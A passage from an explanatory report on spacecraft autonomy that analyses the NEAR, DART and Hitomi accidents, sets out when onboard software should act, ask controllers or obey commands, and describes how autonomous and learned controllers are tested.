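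The abort alone would have done little harm, since the team had already loaded a replacement burn for the next day. The script of stored commands that the computer ran after the abort caused the damage. NEAR controlled its orientation with thrusters during a burn and with *reaction wheels* at other times. These wheels turn a spacecraft one way by spinning faster the other way. The script should have switched control back to the wheels, but that command was missing.

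| Time after the abort | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The computer starts turning the probe by 19 degrees with its thrusters, to face the solar panels to the Sun |
| 24 s | The script cuts power to the thrusters while the probe is still turning at about one degree per second |
| 37 s | NEAR's radio signal disappears |
| 5 min | The panels still do not face the Sun, and a fault rule puts the probe into a lower safe mode |
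| 37 min 52 s | The computer starts firing thrusters to remove the excess rotation |
| 42 min 53 s | It starts again, because the probe has gained rotation |
| 59 min 24 s | The voltage falls so low that the probe switches off its data recorder, which erases the recording |
| 8.5 h | The last of 15 such attempts begins |
| 27 h | Controllers receive a signal again |

The wheels could not stop the turn in time, so the panels swung past the Sun. The computer prepared a *momentum dump* to remove the rotation stored in the wheels and the body of the probe. In this procedure, thrusters push against the rotation while the wheels slow down. The thrusters first needed to warm up for 30 minutes, but this took 37 minutes because another software error recorded a wheel at its maximum speed as stationary. The computer therefore calculated that the rotation had fallen to a safe level, and restarted the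 warm-up when the correct figure returned.

The first dump let the probe turn away from the Sun. When the dump ended, the thrusters still had power for a few seconds, and the missing command had left the software set to steer with them. The software fired them to swing the panels back towards the Sun, which added rotation for the next dump to remove.

The second dump took longer than 300 seconds, so a fault rule switched control to a backup computer, which restored the normal settings, including the use of the wheels. In the board's simulations, the probe then recovered quickly, but the real probe made 13 more dumps. After five switches between computers, the rules stopped intervening, as designed, and some of the later dumps lasted more than 15 minutes.

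The board ran 128 simulations and found 17 errors in the software and its settings, but it never fully explained the lost fuel. When contact resumed, NEAR's gyroscopes were in a coarse, noisy mode that they normally enter only when the spacecraft rotates faster than about 11 degrees per second. Noise could have made the computer fire thrusters to correct rotation that wasn't happening, but in the simulations this took 7 to 10 times as much noise as the engineers had measured. Noise also doesn't explain two quiet periods of about one and a half and two and a half hours. Liquid sloshing in the half-full oxidiser tanks may have contributed. The erased recording would probably have shown the cause.

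NEAR's automation eventually saved the probe, though it had also caused much of the trouble. It kept the battery from draining completely, turned the panels back to the Sun and held the probe steady until controllers found it. Controllers could not have done this themselves, because a signal took almost 21 minutes each way. Even if the radio link had held, a command sent in response to the abort could not have arrived before the first dump began.

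The accident used 29 of the 165 kilograms of fuel on board, enough to change the probe's speed by 96 metres per second. NEAR flew past Eros on 23 December, taking more than 1,000 pictures, and made up for the failed burn on 3 January. It entered orbit around Eros on 14 February 2000, 13 months late and with almost no fuel to spare.

The board thought NEAR could probably have used one of its backup burns and arrived on time if the script had not contained the error. The team had reviewed the script and simulated a successful burn, but not an aborted one. When engineers later simulated aborted burns, the error caused problems every time. The script for the 1997 burn had included the missing command, and nobody could say when or why it had disappeared.

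### DART (2005): steering into the target

NASA launched DART, the Demonstration of Autonomous Rendezvous Technology, on 15 April 2005. It was supposed to spend about a day approaching and manoeuvring around MUBLCOM, an old communications satellite, without any help. Its designers gave it no way to receive commands, which they considered consistent with a test of autonomy. About 11 hours after launch, DART hit the satellite.

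DART's software kept a running estimate of the spacecraft's position and velocity and compared it with readings from a GPS receiver. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, if the two differed too much, the software discarded its estimate and started again from the GPS reading. But the receiver's velocity readings were off by about 0.6 metres per second, so each reset put the error back into the estimate. The estimated position then drifted away from the measured one until the software reset again, about every three minutes.

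The software's specification called for it to cope with velocity errors of up to two metres per second. It could not, partly because of the *gain*, the share of any difference between estimate and measurement that the software corrects at each step. NASA's overview does not give the values, but a simplified example shows the effect. Suppose the estimate drifts by 0.6 metres every second, and every second the software removes a fraction *K* of the gap between the estimated and measured positions. The gap levels off at

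$$\frac{0.6}{K}\ \text{metres}$$

The gap is 30 metres with a gain of 0.02 and 60 metres with a gain of 0.01. If the software resets at a gap of 50 metres, it never resets with the higher gain but resets about every three minutes with the lower one. DART's engineers had lowered the gain shortly before launch. The investigators found that the original setting would have stopped the cycle of resets.

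Because of the wrong estimates, DART kept firing its thrusters to correct path errors that did not exist. People on the ground noticed the odd navigation data and later the high propellant use, but they could not intervene.

DART also had a laser sensor that could measure the direction of MUBLCOM from up to 500 metres away, and its distance from within 200 metres. The software would switch on the distance measurement only after DART had flown through an imaginary sphere, 6.3 metres in radius, 200 metres behind the satellite. DART missed the sphere by less than two metres, so the sensor never supplied the distance. It still measured direction accurately, which kept DART pointed straight at the satellite.

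DART's collision avoidance system activated 83 seconds before impact. If DART was already moving at its final speed of 1.5 metres per second, it was then about 125 metres from the satellite, and a deceleration of one centimetre per second squared would have stopped it in time. But the avoidance system used the same position and velocity estimates as the guidance system. At impact, those estimates put DART 130 metres from the satellite and moving away at 0.3 metres per second.

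Nearly four minutes later, with no record of the collision, DART began its planned departure because its software had calculated that the propellant was almost gone. That calculation was also wrong, since about 30% remained. The impact pushed MUBLCOM into a higher orbit without serious damage, and it worked again after an automatic restart.

The team could have found most of these errors before launch. The fault in the receiver's velocity reading was already known, but the team had never installed the correction because most members thought the software did not use that reading. A poorly documented change to the reset rule had made the software use it. The simulator modelled the receiver's velocity measurements as perfect, so no simulation could reveal the problem.

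The gain had a similar history. After most of the hardware tests were done, engineers found that one of their simulations was missing a unit conversion. After correcting it, they lowered the gain, but launch was close and they did not test the new value properly. The investigators blame schedule pressure.

They also blame the way NASA set up the project. NASA chose DART as a cheap, risky experiment, priced at $47 million, and left most design decisions to the contractor, Orbital Sciences Corporation. By launch, the cost had reached $110 million and DART had become a showpiece for NASA's new exploration plans, but NASA had not tightened its supervision. Its overseers treated the raw test data as outside their job. The team also rejected advice from experts, and its analysis of possible failures covered sensors that stopped working but not sensors that gave slightly wrong readings.

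The investigators wanted NASA to use this kind of contract only for early designs. NASA headquarters argued that such contracts can also work for flight experiments, with proper review and management. Headquarters has a reasonable case, because NASA's safety office found that the project had failed to follow existing engineering standards. The investigators also said that a spacecraft approaching another should have a collision sensor completely independent of its main navigation, and that advice is harder to dispute.

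### Hitomi: correcting a rotation that did not exist

On 26 March 2016, five weeks after launch, the 2.7-tonne Japanese X-ray telescope Hitomi turned from one astronomical target to another, a routine operation that did not involve changing its orbit. It performed the turn automatically and partly out of contact with the ground, and seven hours later it had broken apart.

The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016), from Japan's space agency, JAXA, traces the satellite's failure to the correction that its software applied to the gyroscope readings. Gyroscopes measure rotation with a small, steady error. Hitomi's software estimated that error by comparing the gyroscopes with a star tracker, then subtracted it. The designers had made the software react strongly to new data after each turn so that observations could start sooner. This made the estimated error jump briefly, until further star readings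 brought it down.

It had worked on earlier turns. This time the star tracker seems to have lost its stars soon after the jump, probably because it was using a default setting that left it too few bright ones. JAXA had planned to adjust the setting later. The estimate froze at the wrong value, and according to the software the satellite was now turning at 21.7 degrees an hour, slower than the hour hand of a clock. (JAXA had to infer parts of this sequence, because the satellite was out of contact.)

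At that rate, the estimated orientation was wrong by one degree in less than three minutes. The star tracker recovered within about four minutes and gave correct readings, but the designers had programmed the software to reject any star reading that differed from its estimate by more than one degree. The software therefore rejected them all from then on, much as Hakuto-R's software later rejected its altimeter's readings.

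The computer used the reaction wheels to try to stop the imaginary rotation, and this gave the satellite a real rotation of the same size. The solar panels slowly turned away from the Sun. Hitomi had a Sun sensor that could have revealed this, but it was accurate over a range of only 20 degrees, while the satellite could point up to 30 degrees from the Sun in normal use. The designers feared needless interruptions to observing, so they had the software check the Sun's direction using its own estimate of orientation instead. By that estimate, the panels still faced the Sun, but they were pointing about 123 degrees away from it by the last radio contact, which ended at 10:04 in the morning.

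Meanwhile the wheels were storing more and more momentum. Hitomi normally removed it with electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field, but these were also working from the wrong orientation. Shortly after the last contact, the wheels passed their limit. The software treated this as a wheel failure and switched to a safe mode that used thrusters.

This safe mode used the real Sun sensor, so it might have saved Hitomi. But on 28 February, controllers had uploaded new thruster settings to account for a long boom the satellite had just extended, and six of the values had the wrong sign. An operator at a support company had copied the numbers from one program to another without knowing that the negative ones had to become positive.

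JAXA gives a simplified example of the effect. Suppose the computer has to turn the satellite in the negative direction about one axis, which requires thrusters 2 and 4. The last column shows the firing times after the software subtracts the smallest time from all four, a final step meant to save fuel.

| Thruster | Correct firing time | Time with the wrong signs | Time after the fuel-saving step |
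|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | −100 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 4 | 100 | −100 | 0 |

A thruster can't fire for a negative length of time, so a simple check could have stopped the computer there. Instead, the fuel-saving step turned the negative values into positive firing times for the opposite pair of thrusters, and each attempt to slow the rotation made it faster. JAXA calculates that the boom would break at around 100 degrees per second and the solar panels at 150. The satellite broke up at about 10:37, roughly half an hour after it entered safe mode. JAXA gave up trying to recover it on 28 April. Gizmodo puts the loss at $273 million.

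People had more than four hours to step in. Hitomi passed over ground stations at 05:49, 07:31 and 09:52, and each time its data showed the wrong orientation. Its designers had considered an automatic alarm for when the spacecraft kept rejecting star readings, but they decided that ground staff could watch for this, and nobody properly told the staff. Spaceflight101's *Cutting Corners & Lack of Operational Protocols doomed Japan’s Hitomi Observatory* reports that engineers did not respond because they had no instructions for that case.

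The operator who made the mistake was doing the task for the first time, with developers' tools that had no manual. A colleague was supposed to test the new settings in a simulator but did not understand that this was necessary, and JAXA did not check whether it had been done. The agency also admits that it specified good observing conditions in detail but set few safety requirements for the satellite.

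### What the accidents have in common

| | Clementine (1994) | NEAR (1998) | DART (2005) | Hitomi (2016) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Computer fault | Normal jolt at engine start | GPS velocity wrong by 0.6 m/s | Loss of star readings after a turn |
| False conclusion | Not known | The engine is pushing sideways | The target is 130 m away and receding | The satellite is rotating |
| Missing check | A working limit on firing time | A simulated abort | An independent measure of distance | The real Sun sensor; a test of the thruster settings |
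| Time available | 11 minutes | 37 seconds before contact ended | 83 seconds after avoidance began | About 6 hours |
| Could a person have intervened? | Unclear | No, the signal delay was too long | No, it could not receive commands | Yes, during three ground passes |

Badly set limits contributed to the three later accidents, but loosening them would have created other dangers. With a much higher limit, NEAR might have kept firing an engine that really was pushing it off course. Both NEAR and Hitomi needed rules that also accounted for time. NEAR's computer treated a jolt of a few hundredths of a second as a serious fault, while Hitomi's rejected its star tracker for six hours without treating that as a fault at all. JAXA now advises that no satellite should ignore its star tracker for long and rely on its own estimate. DART's problem was different, because its software had no safe response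 if the spacecraft missed its sphere. Without a measured distance, the sensible default would have been to stop approaching.

Errors in recovery software can stay hidden much longer than errors in normal operations. If the command to start an engine is wrong, the team finds out at the first burn. NEAR's faulty abort script and Hitomi's faulty thruster settings had no effect until something else went wrong and the spacecraft was already in trouble. By then, Hitomi had carried its wrong settings for almost four weeks.

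A backup is much less useful if it shares the main system's errors. Suppose a navigation system fails in 1 of every 100 approaches, and a collision monitor fails 1 in every 100 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both systems fail in 1 approach in 10,000. If a tenth of the navigation failures also disable the monitor, this rises to about 1 in 900. DART's monitor took all its data from the navigation system, so a navigation failure was likely to disable the monitor too. Hitomi's check on the Sun's direction had the same weakness.

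Spare hardware doesn't necessarily help. NEAR switched five times between two control computers that ran the same software. The first switch restored the correct settings, but neither computer could correct a flaw they shared.

Independent checks also have drawbacks. Using Hitomi's Sun sensor as a check would have caused some needless interruptions, though JAXA suggests that a sensor with a wider view could have avoided them. A second source of data doesn't help if the software relies on the wrong one, as Schiaparelli's did.

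Late changes to settings contributed to the loss of both DART and Hitomi. Engineers often check a new number less carefully than new code, although Hoffman and colleagues warn that wrong parameters "can be every bit as deadly". The danger is in using a new value before anyone has tested it with the rest of the system. Banning late changes would be a mistake, because Deep Space 1's navigation became far more accurate after engineers replaced its software in flight.

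Human supervision failed for a different reason each time. DART's staff saw the problem but could not send commands. The difficulty with the Nauka module was similar but less complete. Hitomi's staff could send commands but did not know what the data meant. NEAR's controllers were ready and knew their spacecraft well but were too far away to intervene in time.

### Why these accidents do not give a failure rate

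Four accidents cannot show how often automatic manoeuvres fail. Public agencies investigated these cases because they were expensive and embarrassing. A company that loses a small satellite may publish nothing, and even NASA withheld the full report on DART because of export controls. Successful manoeuvres rarely get a report, so nobody can count the attempts.

SpaceX reported 22 Starlink failures for the half-year to May 2026, or about 1 in 9,400 avoidance manoeuvres. This rate can't be compared with the loss of DART, because a small burn in a familiar orbit is far easier than a first attempt at meeting another satellite.

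The same faults can occur on successful flights. NEAR's engine jolted the probe in 1997 without stopping the burn, and Hitomi's star tracker had malfunctioned 19 times before 26 March. A useful failure rate would have to include such warnings and similar manoeuvres that people commanded from the ground and got wrong.

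## When should the system act, ask or obey?

A spacecraft's computer should act alone when waiting for a person would risk more than a needless manoeuvre would. A first comparison uses four numbers: *p*, the chance that the threat is real; *L*, the loss if it is real and the spacecraft does nothing; *C*, the loss from a needless manoeuvre; and *r*, the chance that a sound human answer arrives in time.

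A computer that acts at once makes a mistake only if the threat is false, so its expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *C*, where *p* is the probability that the threat is real and *C* is the loss from acting needlessly. A computer that asks and waits for an answer makes a mistake only if the threat is real and no answer arrives, so its expected loss is *p* × (1 − *r*) × *L*, where *r* is the probability that an answer arrives and *L* is the loss from failing to act. The better choice is the one with the smaller expected loss.

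### The same threat in three situations

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that the threat is real, and we count losing the spacecraft as 1,000 units of harm and a needless burn as one. If the computer asks, there is an even chance that a person will answer in time. The expected harm is 0.9 units if it acts and 50 if it asks, so it should act.

If the warning comes days ahead, *r* might rise to 0.999. Asking then risks only 0.1 units, so the computer should ask. If *r* is below 0.991, the computer does better to make the burn without asking.

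Now suppose a needless manoeuvre means a loss of 600 units, because the mission gives up a landing that it cannot attempt again for years. Acting then has an expected loss of 540, compared with 50 for asking if there is an even chance of an answer, so the computer should ask even though time is short. If nobody can answer, it should do nothing, because the expected loss is then only 100.

The rule ignores the demand that asking places on a controller's attention. If interrupting a controller is worse than making a needless burn, asking is never worthwhile, however reliable the answer. Starlink, with a burn every 76 seconds, has probably reached that point. *CAMmary* (2025), a review of methods for designing avoidance burns, predicts that keeping a person in the loop will soon be unsustainable, both economically and practically.

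### Human error and failed burns

The rule also assumes that people judge perfectly. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* gives a fuller comparison, which requires the rates of missed failures and false alarms for both the person and the machine. In the example with days of warning, if the controller wrongly rejects one necessary burn in 50, asking risks about 2.1 units instead of 0.1. Acting risks 0.9, so it becomes the better choice.

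A controller can also approve every request without adding anything. The computer calculates *p*, and a controller who sees only that number can't correct it. An answer is worth waiting for if the controller knows something the computer doesn't, such as another operator's plan.

Burns can fail too, and waiting may make them less effective. Suppose an immediate burn removes the threat nine times in ten, but a burn made after waiting for an answer does so only eight times in ten. Even with *r* at 0.999, acting now risks about 11 units and asking risks about 20.

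A needless burn can also do damage, as NEAR and DART (2005) showed. If such a burn has a 6% chance of destroying the spacecraft, the expected loss from it rises from 1 unit to 61. In the first example, the expected loss is then 55 units if the computer acts and 50 if it asks, so it should ask.

### What should silence mean?

The calculation so far has been for approval by consent, where an unanswered request stops the burn. Under approval by exception, the burn goes ahead unless someone vetoes it. The computer would then make a mistake only if the threat was false and no veto arrived, so the expected loss would be (1 − *p*) × (1 − *r*) × *C*.

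| Situation | Act at once | Ask; silence stops the burn | Ask; silence lets it go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap burn, *r* = 0.5 | 0.9 | 50 | 0.45 |
| Cheap burn, *r* = 0.999 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.0009 |
| Costly manoeuvre, *r* = 0.5 | 540 | 50 | 270 |

If waiting does no harm, the best policy for a cheap burn is to ask and then go ahead if nobody replies. For the costly manoeuvre, it is to ask and stay put. The chance of getting an answer has no effect on which default is better. Silence should let the burn go ahead if

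$$p > \frac{C}{C+L}$$

The dividing line is about 1 in 1,000 for the cheap burn and 37.5% for the costly one.

Under this formula, dodging once the collision probability reaches 1 in 10,000 makes sense if a collision would be about 10,000 times as bad as a needless burn. Starlink's limit of 3 in 10 million implies a ratio of about 3.3 million.

Letting the computer decide after a time-out works only if it decides well. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes software assistants that rescheduled meetings for a research group. At first, an assistant that had asked its user a question would wait indefinitely for an answer, while the user's colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers added a five-minute limit, after which the assistant made the decision itself, and one assistant then wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

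Another assistant postponed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. The researchers solved this by having it plan a whole sequence in advance, for example to ask, postpone once by long enough, ask again and only then decide. They also let users forbid particular actions. A cancelled meeting is a minor loss, but a satellite could fail in the same way if a time-out triggered a burn that its software was not competent to judge.

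### How long should a veto stay open?

In the model used by Scerri and colleagues, the value of a decision is its expected quality minus the cost of the delay. If the quality of each party's decision stays constant, the best moment for the computer to stop waiting is when

$$h\,(Q_{\text{person}} - Q_{\text{computer}}) = w$$

Here *h* is the chance per minute that a person who has not yet answered will do so, the term in brackets is how much better the person's decision would be than the computer's, and *w* is the harm done by waiting another minute. Suppose the controller has a 5% chance of answering in the next minute, and the answer would be worth 20 units more than the computer's own choice. Waiting that minute gains one unit on average (5% of 20), so the computer should wait if the delay does less than one unit of harm.

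Delaying a debris dodge increases the burn slightly at first and much more later. In the earlier example, waiting from twelve hours before the encounter to eleven raises the burn from 2.5 to 2.8 millimetres per second, while waiting from two and a half hours to ninety minutes raises it from 12 to 20. A veto can therefore stay open for most of the day, but should close a few hours before the encounter.

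Controllers must also have a chance to use their veto. *Astroscale's Activities on Late collision Avoidance and the CREAM 2 Programme* (2022) notes that satellites traditionally use a single ground station, so a late decision may not reach them in time. Controllers have no veto in a six-hour window if the satellite never passes over the station, but a two-hour window with two passes can be enough, because the satellite can send its plan during the first pass and receive the veto during the second.

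### Approving small corrections in advance

For routine corrections, people can approve a set of limits instead of each burn. The French space agency, CNES, did this with Demeter, a small science satellite that began correcting its own orbit in April 2005. Lamy, Julien and Flamenbaum report in *Four Year Experience of Operational Implementation of Autonomous Orbit Control* that no burn could exceed 11 millimetres per second. In normal operation, Demeter could burn at most twice a week, in slots on Wednesdays and Sundays that ground controllers could cancel. One program calculated the burn, and another checked its size and date before turning it into commands.

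CNES also feared that if the radio link to the satellite failed, nobody could cancel the burns Demeter planned, so it added a separate lock that could keep burns out of the queue. The lock blocked the first burn Demeter planned. The software was designed to tolerate a missed burn, so it kept calculating, and Demeter made its first burn four days later, once ground controllers had authorised it. Demeter had made 219 burns by August 2009.

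Permission to burn also expired unless controllers renewed it. They uploaded at most six slots at a time, enough for three weeks at two a week. If they had lost the link for longer than that, the burns would have stopped.

A cap on each burn does not limit the total, as NEAR's timers showed. One burn of 11 millimetres per second shifts a satellite by nearly three kilometres in a day, so Demeter's weekly limit mattered as much as its cap on each burn.

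Tight limits on automatic burns also slow a satellite's recovery. After controllers moved Demeter to avoid Essaim, a formation of four satellites, its automatic burns took about four months to bring it back. CNES found a better strategy for later returns, but the limits still slowed them.

CNES has since used automatic orbit correction on its CSO observation satellites, according to Grauby's master's thesis, *Autonomous collision avoidance algorithm*. The satellites fire their thrusters within agreed slots and send a report to the ground afterwards, so they must stay very close to their planned orbits for ground antennas to find them. The head of the team that operates the satellite still decides whether to dodge debris.

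Other designs require approval for different decisions. At Level 3 of the scale in *Levels of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2025), a spacecraft may respond to faults and risks without approval, but must submit its overall mission plans for approval. *LLMSat* (2024), a research design for a spacecraft run by a language model, requires mission control's permission for any action above a set level of risk.

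Even a small correction by one satellite may matter to its neighbours. In the simulations reported in *Autonomous Orbit Control for Routine Station-Keeping*, a satellite kept itself within two kilometres of its planned position along the track and one kilometre across it. Two kilometres is five times the predicted miss distance in the earlier debris example. Unless the satellite announces its burns, its neighbours have to assume it could be anywhere in that region.

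### A dodge, an orbit insertion and a docking

Operators usually have time to approve a burn to avoid debris. They receive warnings up to seven days ahead and start preparing the burn two or three days before the encounter, as *Astroscale's Activities on Late collision Avoidance and the CREAM 2 Programme* describes. A sensible arrangement is to upload the burn early and let it go ahead unless someone cancels it. At a collision probability of 1 in 3,000, letting it go ahead by default is right if a collision would be at least 3,000 times as bad as a needless burn. If two operators have agreed that one satellite will stay on course, that satellite has to default to not burning unless someone approves it.

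Grauby suggests that the satellite could adjust an uploaded avoidance maneuver until the last moment, or cancel it if later data showed it was unnecessary. CNES tested the planning part with its ASTERIA software on OPS-SAT, a small ESA satellite. OPS-SAT had no engine, and CNES supplied artificial warnings, so the test could not show how well the maneuvers would have worked. A late cancellation just saves a burn if the other object is debris, but if it is a working satellite, the cancellation makes the forecast its operator is using wrong. This is why NASA wants satellites to fly their burns as announced.

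The choice is easier for an orbit insertion, because no answer from Earth can arrive in time. People exercise their authority days earlier by approving the critical sequence, and the spacecraft continues the burn if it hears nothing more from them.

The same spacecraft can have the opposite default for smaller corrections, making no burn unless controllers send the commands. In August 2007, trouble with a ground antenna prevented controllers from sending Cassini the commands for a course correction. Missing the burn was acceptable because there was a backup slot, which NASA reports the team used.

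During a docking, the computer should need permission to come closer but not to stop or back away. Suppose a collision is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary retreat. The computer should then retreat, without asking, once the chance of a collision reaches about 1 in 1,000. If the approach is still safe but the computer is waiting for permission, it can hold at a planned stopping point. Holding uses propellant, so the computer also needs a time limit, after which it retreats.

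The default must change once the spacecraft has docked, because an automatic retreat could then turn the whole station, as Nauka's apparently did.

### Should authority shrink when the data get worse?

Oktenli (2026), in *A collision probability is not permission to maneuver*, argues that an estimated collision probability should not by itself give a satellite's software the right to move the satellite. He wants the software to have less authority as its evidence gets worse, including when the data are old, the models disagree or the operators cannot reach each other. He calls this *authority contraction*. He accepts small, reversible corrections within limits that people have approved beforehand, but argues that software should not gain wider discretion "merely because time is running out".

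This seems to conflict with the act-or-ask rule, because acting looks better as time runs out and an answer becomes less likely. The cancelled research meeting supports Oktenli, since the time-out left the assistant with a decision it could not make well. The two positions are compatible if the passing of time only removes the need to ask, without permitting any new actions.

A more serious objection is that spacecraft often lose contact and good data just when they most need to look after themselves. NASA requires crewed spacecraft to keep performing, without help from Earth, any function whose loss would be catastrophic, and it advises designers to consider cases where the crew is absent or incapacitated. A system that gave up its authority whenever it lost contact could not meet that requirement.

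The Demeter satellite came close to showing the danger of relying on automatic burns. In December 2006, CNES was counting on them to keep Demeter clear of Essaim when a solar flare caused a magnetic storm. Lamy and colleagues report that the storm's effect on the orbit was equivalent to a change in height of about 11 metres. The new data did not fit the software's model, so the software's consistency checks rejected the data and cancelled further burn calculations.

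The model was out of date, so it conflicted with correct data. A change of 11 metres shifts a satellite along its track by about 1.5 kilometres a day, and a burn of roughly six millimetres per second, about half of Demeter's cap, would have corrected it. Controllers restored the system with a single command, but without a working link Demeter would have kept drifting.

Carrying on can be worse than stopping. DART (2005) and Hitomi both kept correcting errors that existed only in their estimates, and a rule that reduced their authority might have helped.

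Lost contact lowers *r*, which favours acting, but poor data favour asking because they make *p* unreliable and a harmful burn more likely.

| | The link works | The link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Good data | Ask if there is time | Act within the approved limits |
| Poor data | Ask, and request more tracking | Carry out only the response approved for this case |

If both fail, Oktenli would let the system carry out the safest response that people had already authorised for cases where the evidence is poor. Choosing that response is hard. Stopping all burns is sensible for a satellite with no close neighbours, but it was a poor choice for Demeter near Essaim, and a lander cannot stop in mid-descent.

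*Glass Box at Orbit* (2026) describes a design for small satellites that issues no autonomous decision unless six separate components are all within verified limits. So far the design exists only in simulation. This rule protects well against reckless burns, but one bad reading could block a burn that the satellite urgently needed.

Poor data can also be a reason to ask for help sooner. According to Grauby, CNES multiplies each object's covariance by factors usually between 0.25 and 4, and uses the highest resulting collision probability. In the earlier example with standard deviations of 2,000 and 1,000 metres, a factor of 0.25 halves both and raises the probability from 1 in 41,000 to 1 in 11,000. A satellite could use the higher figure to decide when to ask for help, without gaining any more authority to move without approval.

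People have to decide before an emergency when the system should act, ask or obey. *Decisions without deciders* (The Space Review, August 2026) makes this argument about military and commercial space systems, mainly those that allocate bandwidth or imagery in a crisis. It also calls for a record of what the system observed, how confident it was, which options it scored and which version of its model was running. For a satellite, such a record could show whether a strict limit had stopped a bad burn or a good one.

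Demeter sent down enough data for engineers to rerun its software on the ground and quickly explain every unusual event. As their confidence grew, they reduced routine monitoring to a few plots, checked about once a week. The decisions of more capable spacecraft will be harder to follow. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) examines the tools operators would need to tell such a spacecraft what they want and to reconstruct its decisions afterwards.

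Light monitoring saves work but may leave people less prepared to step in. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) warned that automating an industrial process can increase the problems with its human operator instead of removing them. A controller who looks at a satellite once a week may be slow to judge a request that needs an answer within the hour. Designers should therefore not assume that *r* stays the same as automation improves.

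### When may software refuse a command?

Software may refuse a human command if obeying it is likely to do more harm than blocking it. Let *q* be the chance that the command is a mistake, *D* the damage from obeying a mistaken command, and *F* the cost of blocking a correct one. Refusing is better if

$$q\,D > (1-q)\,F$$

Suppose *D* is 1,000 units. If a refusal does one unit of harm because the controller can confirm the command at the next contact, the software should refuse once the chance of a mistake exceeds about 1 in 1,000. If blocking a correct command in an emergency would also do 1,000 units of harm, the software should obey unless the command is more likely to be wrong than right. A request for confirmation is therefore much easier to justify than a final refusal.

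The simplest checks detect commands that a spacecraft cannot carry out. In May 2003, a command sequence on Cassini specified an invalid pointing direction. SpaceRef's *Cassini Significant Event Report For Week Ending 05/16/03* (2003) says the attitude control system then put the spacecraft into safe mode, where it stayed in contact with the ground. Cassini was still more than a year from Saturn, so it could reject the command and stop without losing much.

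A legitimate manoeuvre can fail a check too. In January 1999, Cassini entered safe mode during a very slow roll. Engineers traced the cause to the manoeuvre's geometry, which had produced a larger change than the software allowed for, according to NASA (1999).

*Keep-out zones* are regions that a spacecraft must not enter or directions in which it must not point. A telescope may have one around the Sun, and a space station may have one around itself. The software must predict where a command will lead, because a check at the boundary comes too late. Suppose a cargo ship must stay at least 200 metres from a station, is approaching at one metre per second and can brake at one centimetre per second squared. It needs 50 metres to stop, so the software must refuse any command to keep going once the ship is 250 metres away.

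Keep-out zones need exceptions. A ship cleared to dock has to enter the station's zone, and a damaged spacecraft may have to point near the Sun for a minute to save its battery. Without exceptions, a rule meant to prevent one accident can cause another.

The greatest danger is a lock-out that nobody can lift. Suppose a faulty sensor reading places a spacecraft inside a keep-out zone, and the software rejects every manoeuvre. If the command to ignore that sensor has to pass the same check, the software will reject it too. The override therefore needs a separate route, such as the direct-to-hardware commands that ECSS allows for interrupting a move into safe mode.

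Aviation has a rule similar to NASA's on crew override, but with a different exception. *Automatic power or thrust control systems*, in the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires that a flight crew be able to override automatic engine control unless its failure is extremely remote. It also requires a safeguard against switching the system off by accident.

If an override on a spacecraft is too easy to use, it defeats the purpose of the check it bypasses. Designers can require two separate commands to lift a lock and make the override expire after a set time, such as one orbit. But even a second command takes time, so a crew about to hit a station needs a faster override than controllers planning next week's burn.

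## How are self-steering systems tested, and can learned ones be trusted?

Engineers test a self-steering system in simulation, then on real hardware, and finally in flight, where they give it more authority as it proves reliable. They can run the same tests on software that learned its behaviour, but a good result is weaker evidence, because nobody can predict from a neural network's thousands of numbers what it will do in a situation the tests left out. In space, learned controllers have so far done only jobs that a simpler system could safely stop, such as turning a small satellite to face a new direction.

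### Simulating what might go wrong

Most testing starts with Monte Carlo simulation. A computer simulates the same manoeuvre thousands of times with randomly chosen starting positions, sensor errors and engine performance, and engineers investigate the failures. After *N* runs without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/*N*. At that confidence level, a thousand runs without a failure rule out a rate above about 1 in 330, and ruling out a rate above 1 in a million would take about three million runs.

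Even that holds only for the conditions the simulator models. The simulator for DART (2005) left out the GPS error that led to the spacecraft's collision, so more runs would not have revealed the problem.

In *hardware-in-the-loop* tests, engineers connect the flight computer, and sometimes real sensors and valves, to a simulator that supplies the signals they would receive in space. These tests can reveal calculations that finish in time on a desktop computer but not on the slower flight processor.

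*Fault injection* means breaking something on purpose to see how the system responds. Suppose a lander has 30 parts that can fail, and each failure could begin in any second of a ten-minute descent. That makes 18,000 cases with one failure, which a computer can simulate, but about 157 million with two. Engineers have to choose which cases to test, and they can choose badly. NEAR's team, for example, simulated a successful burn but not an aborted one.

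*Formal verification* uses mathematics to cover every case instead of a sample. In one common form, model checking, engineers write a simplified model of the program, and a tool works through every order in which its parts could act. The number of possible orders grows so fast as the program grows that engineers can usually check only selected parts of the software for selected properties, such as whether two tasks could wait for each other forever.

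### Remote Agent: a fault that appeared only in flight

In May 1999, NASA let a program called Remote Agent run the Deep Space 1 probe, two months before the probe reached the asteroid Braille. Controllers gave Remote Agent goals instead of a list of commands. It made its own plan, carried it out and diagnosed faults that engineers had simulated. About a day into the experiment, Remote Agent failed to switch off the ion engine as planned.

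The cause was a *race condition*, a fault that depends on which of two tasks acts first. One task had to check whether an event had happened and, if not, sleep until another task sent a signal. This time the signal came in the brief gap between the check and the sleep, so the first task kept waiting for a signal that had already been sent, and the plan stalled.

Remote Agent had completed thousands of runs on the ground without showing this fault. Tests can easily miss a rare timing fault. If it occurred once in 10,000 runs on average, a team would have a 90% chance of not seeing it in 1,000 runs.

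Model checking could have revealed the fault. In 1997 a NASA group used it on another part of Remote Agent and found five errors, one of which followed the same pattern as the later failure. But nobody had used it on the module that stalled in flight.

The failure did no harm, because the probe was cruising far from anything it could hit and controllers could take back command. The team judged a repeat unlikely and met the remaining goals in a shorter run a few days later, without first correcting the code. Testing new software during a quiet part of the flight limits the harm such faults can do, though it doesn't prevent them.

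### A monitor that doesn't need to know how to dock

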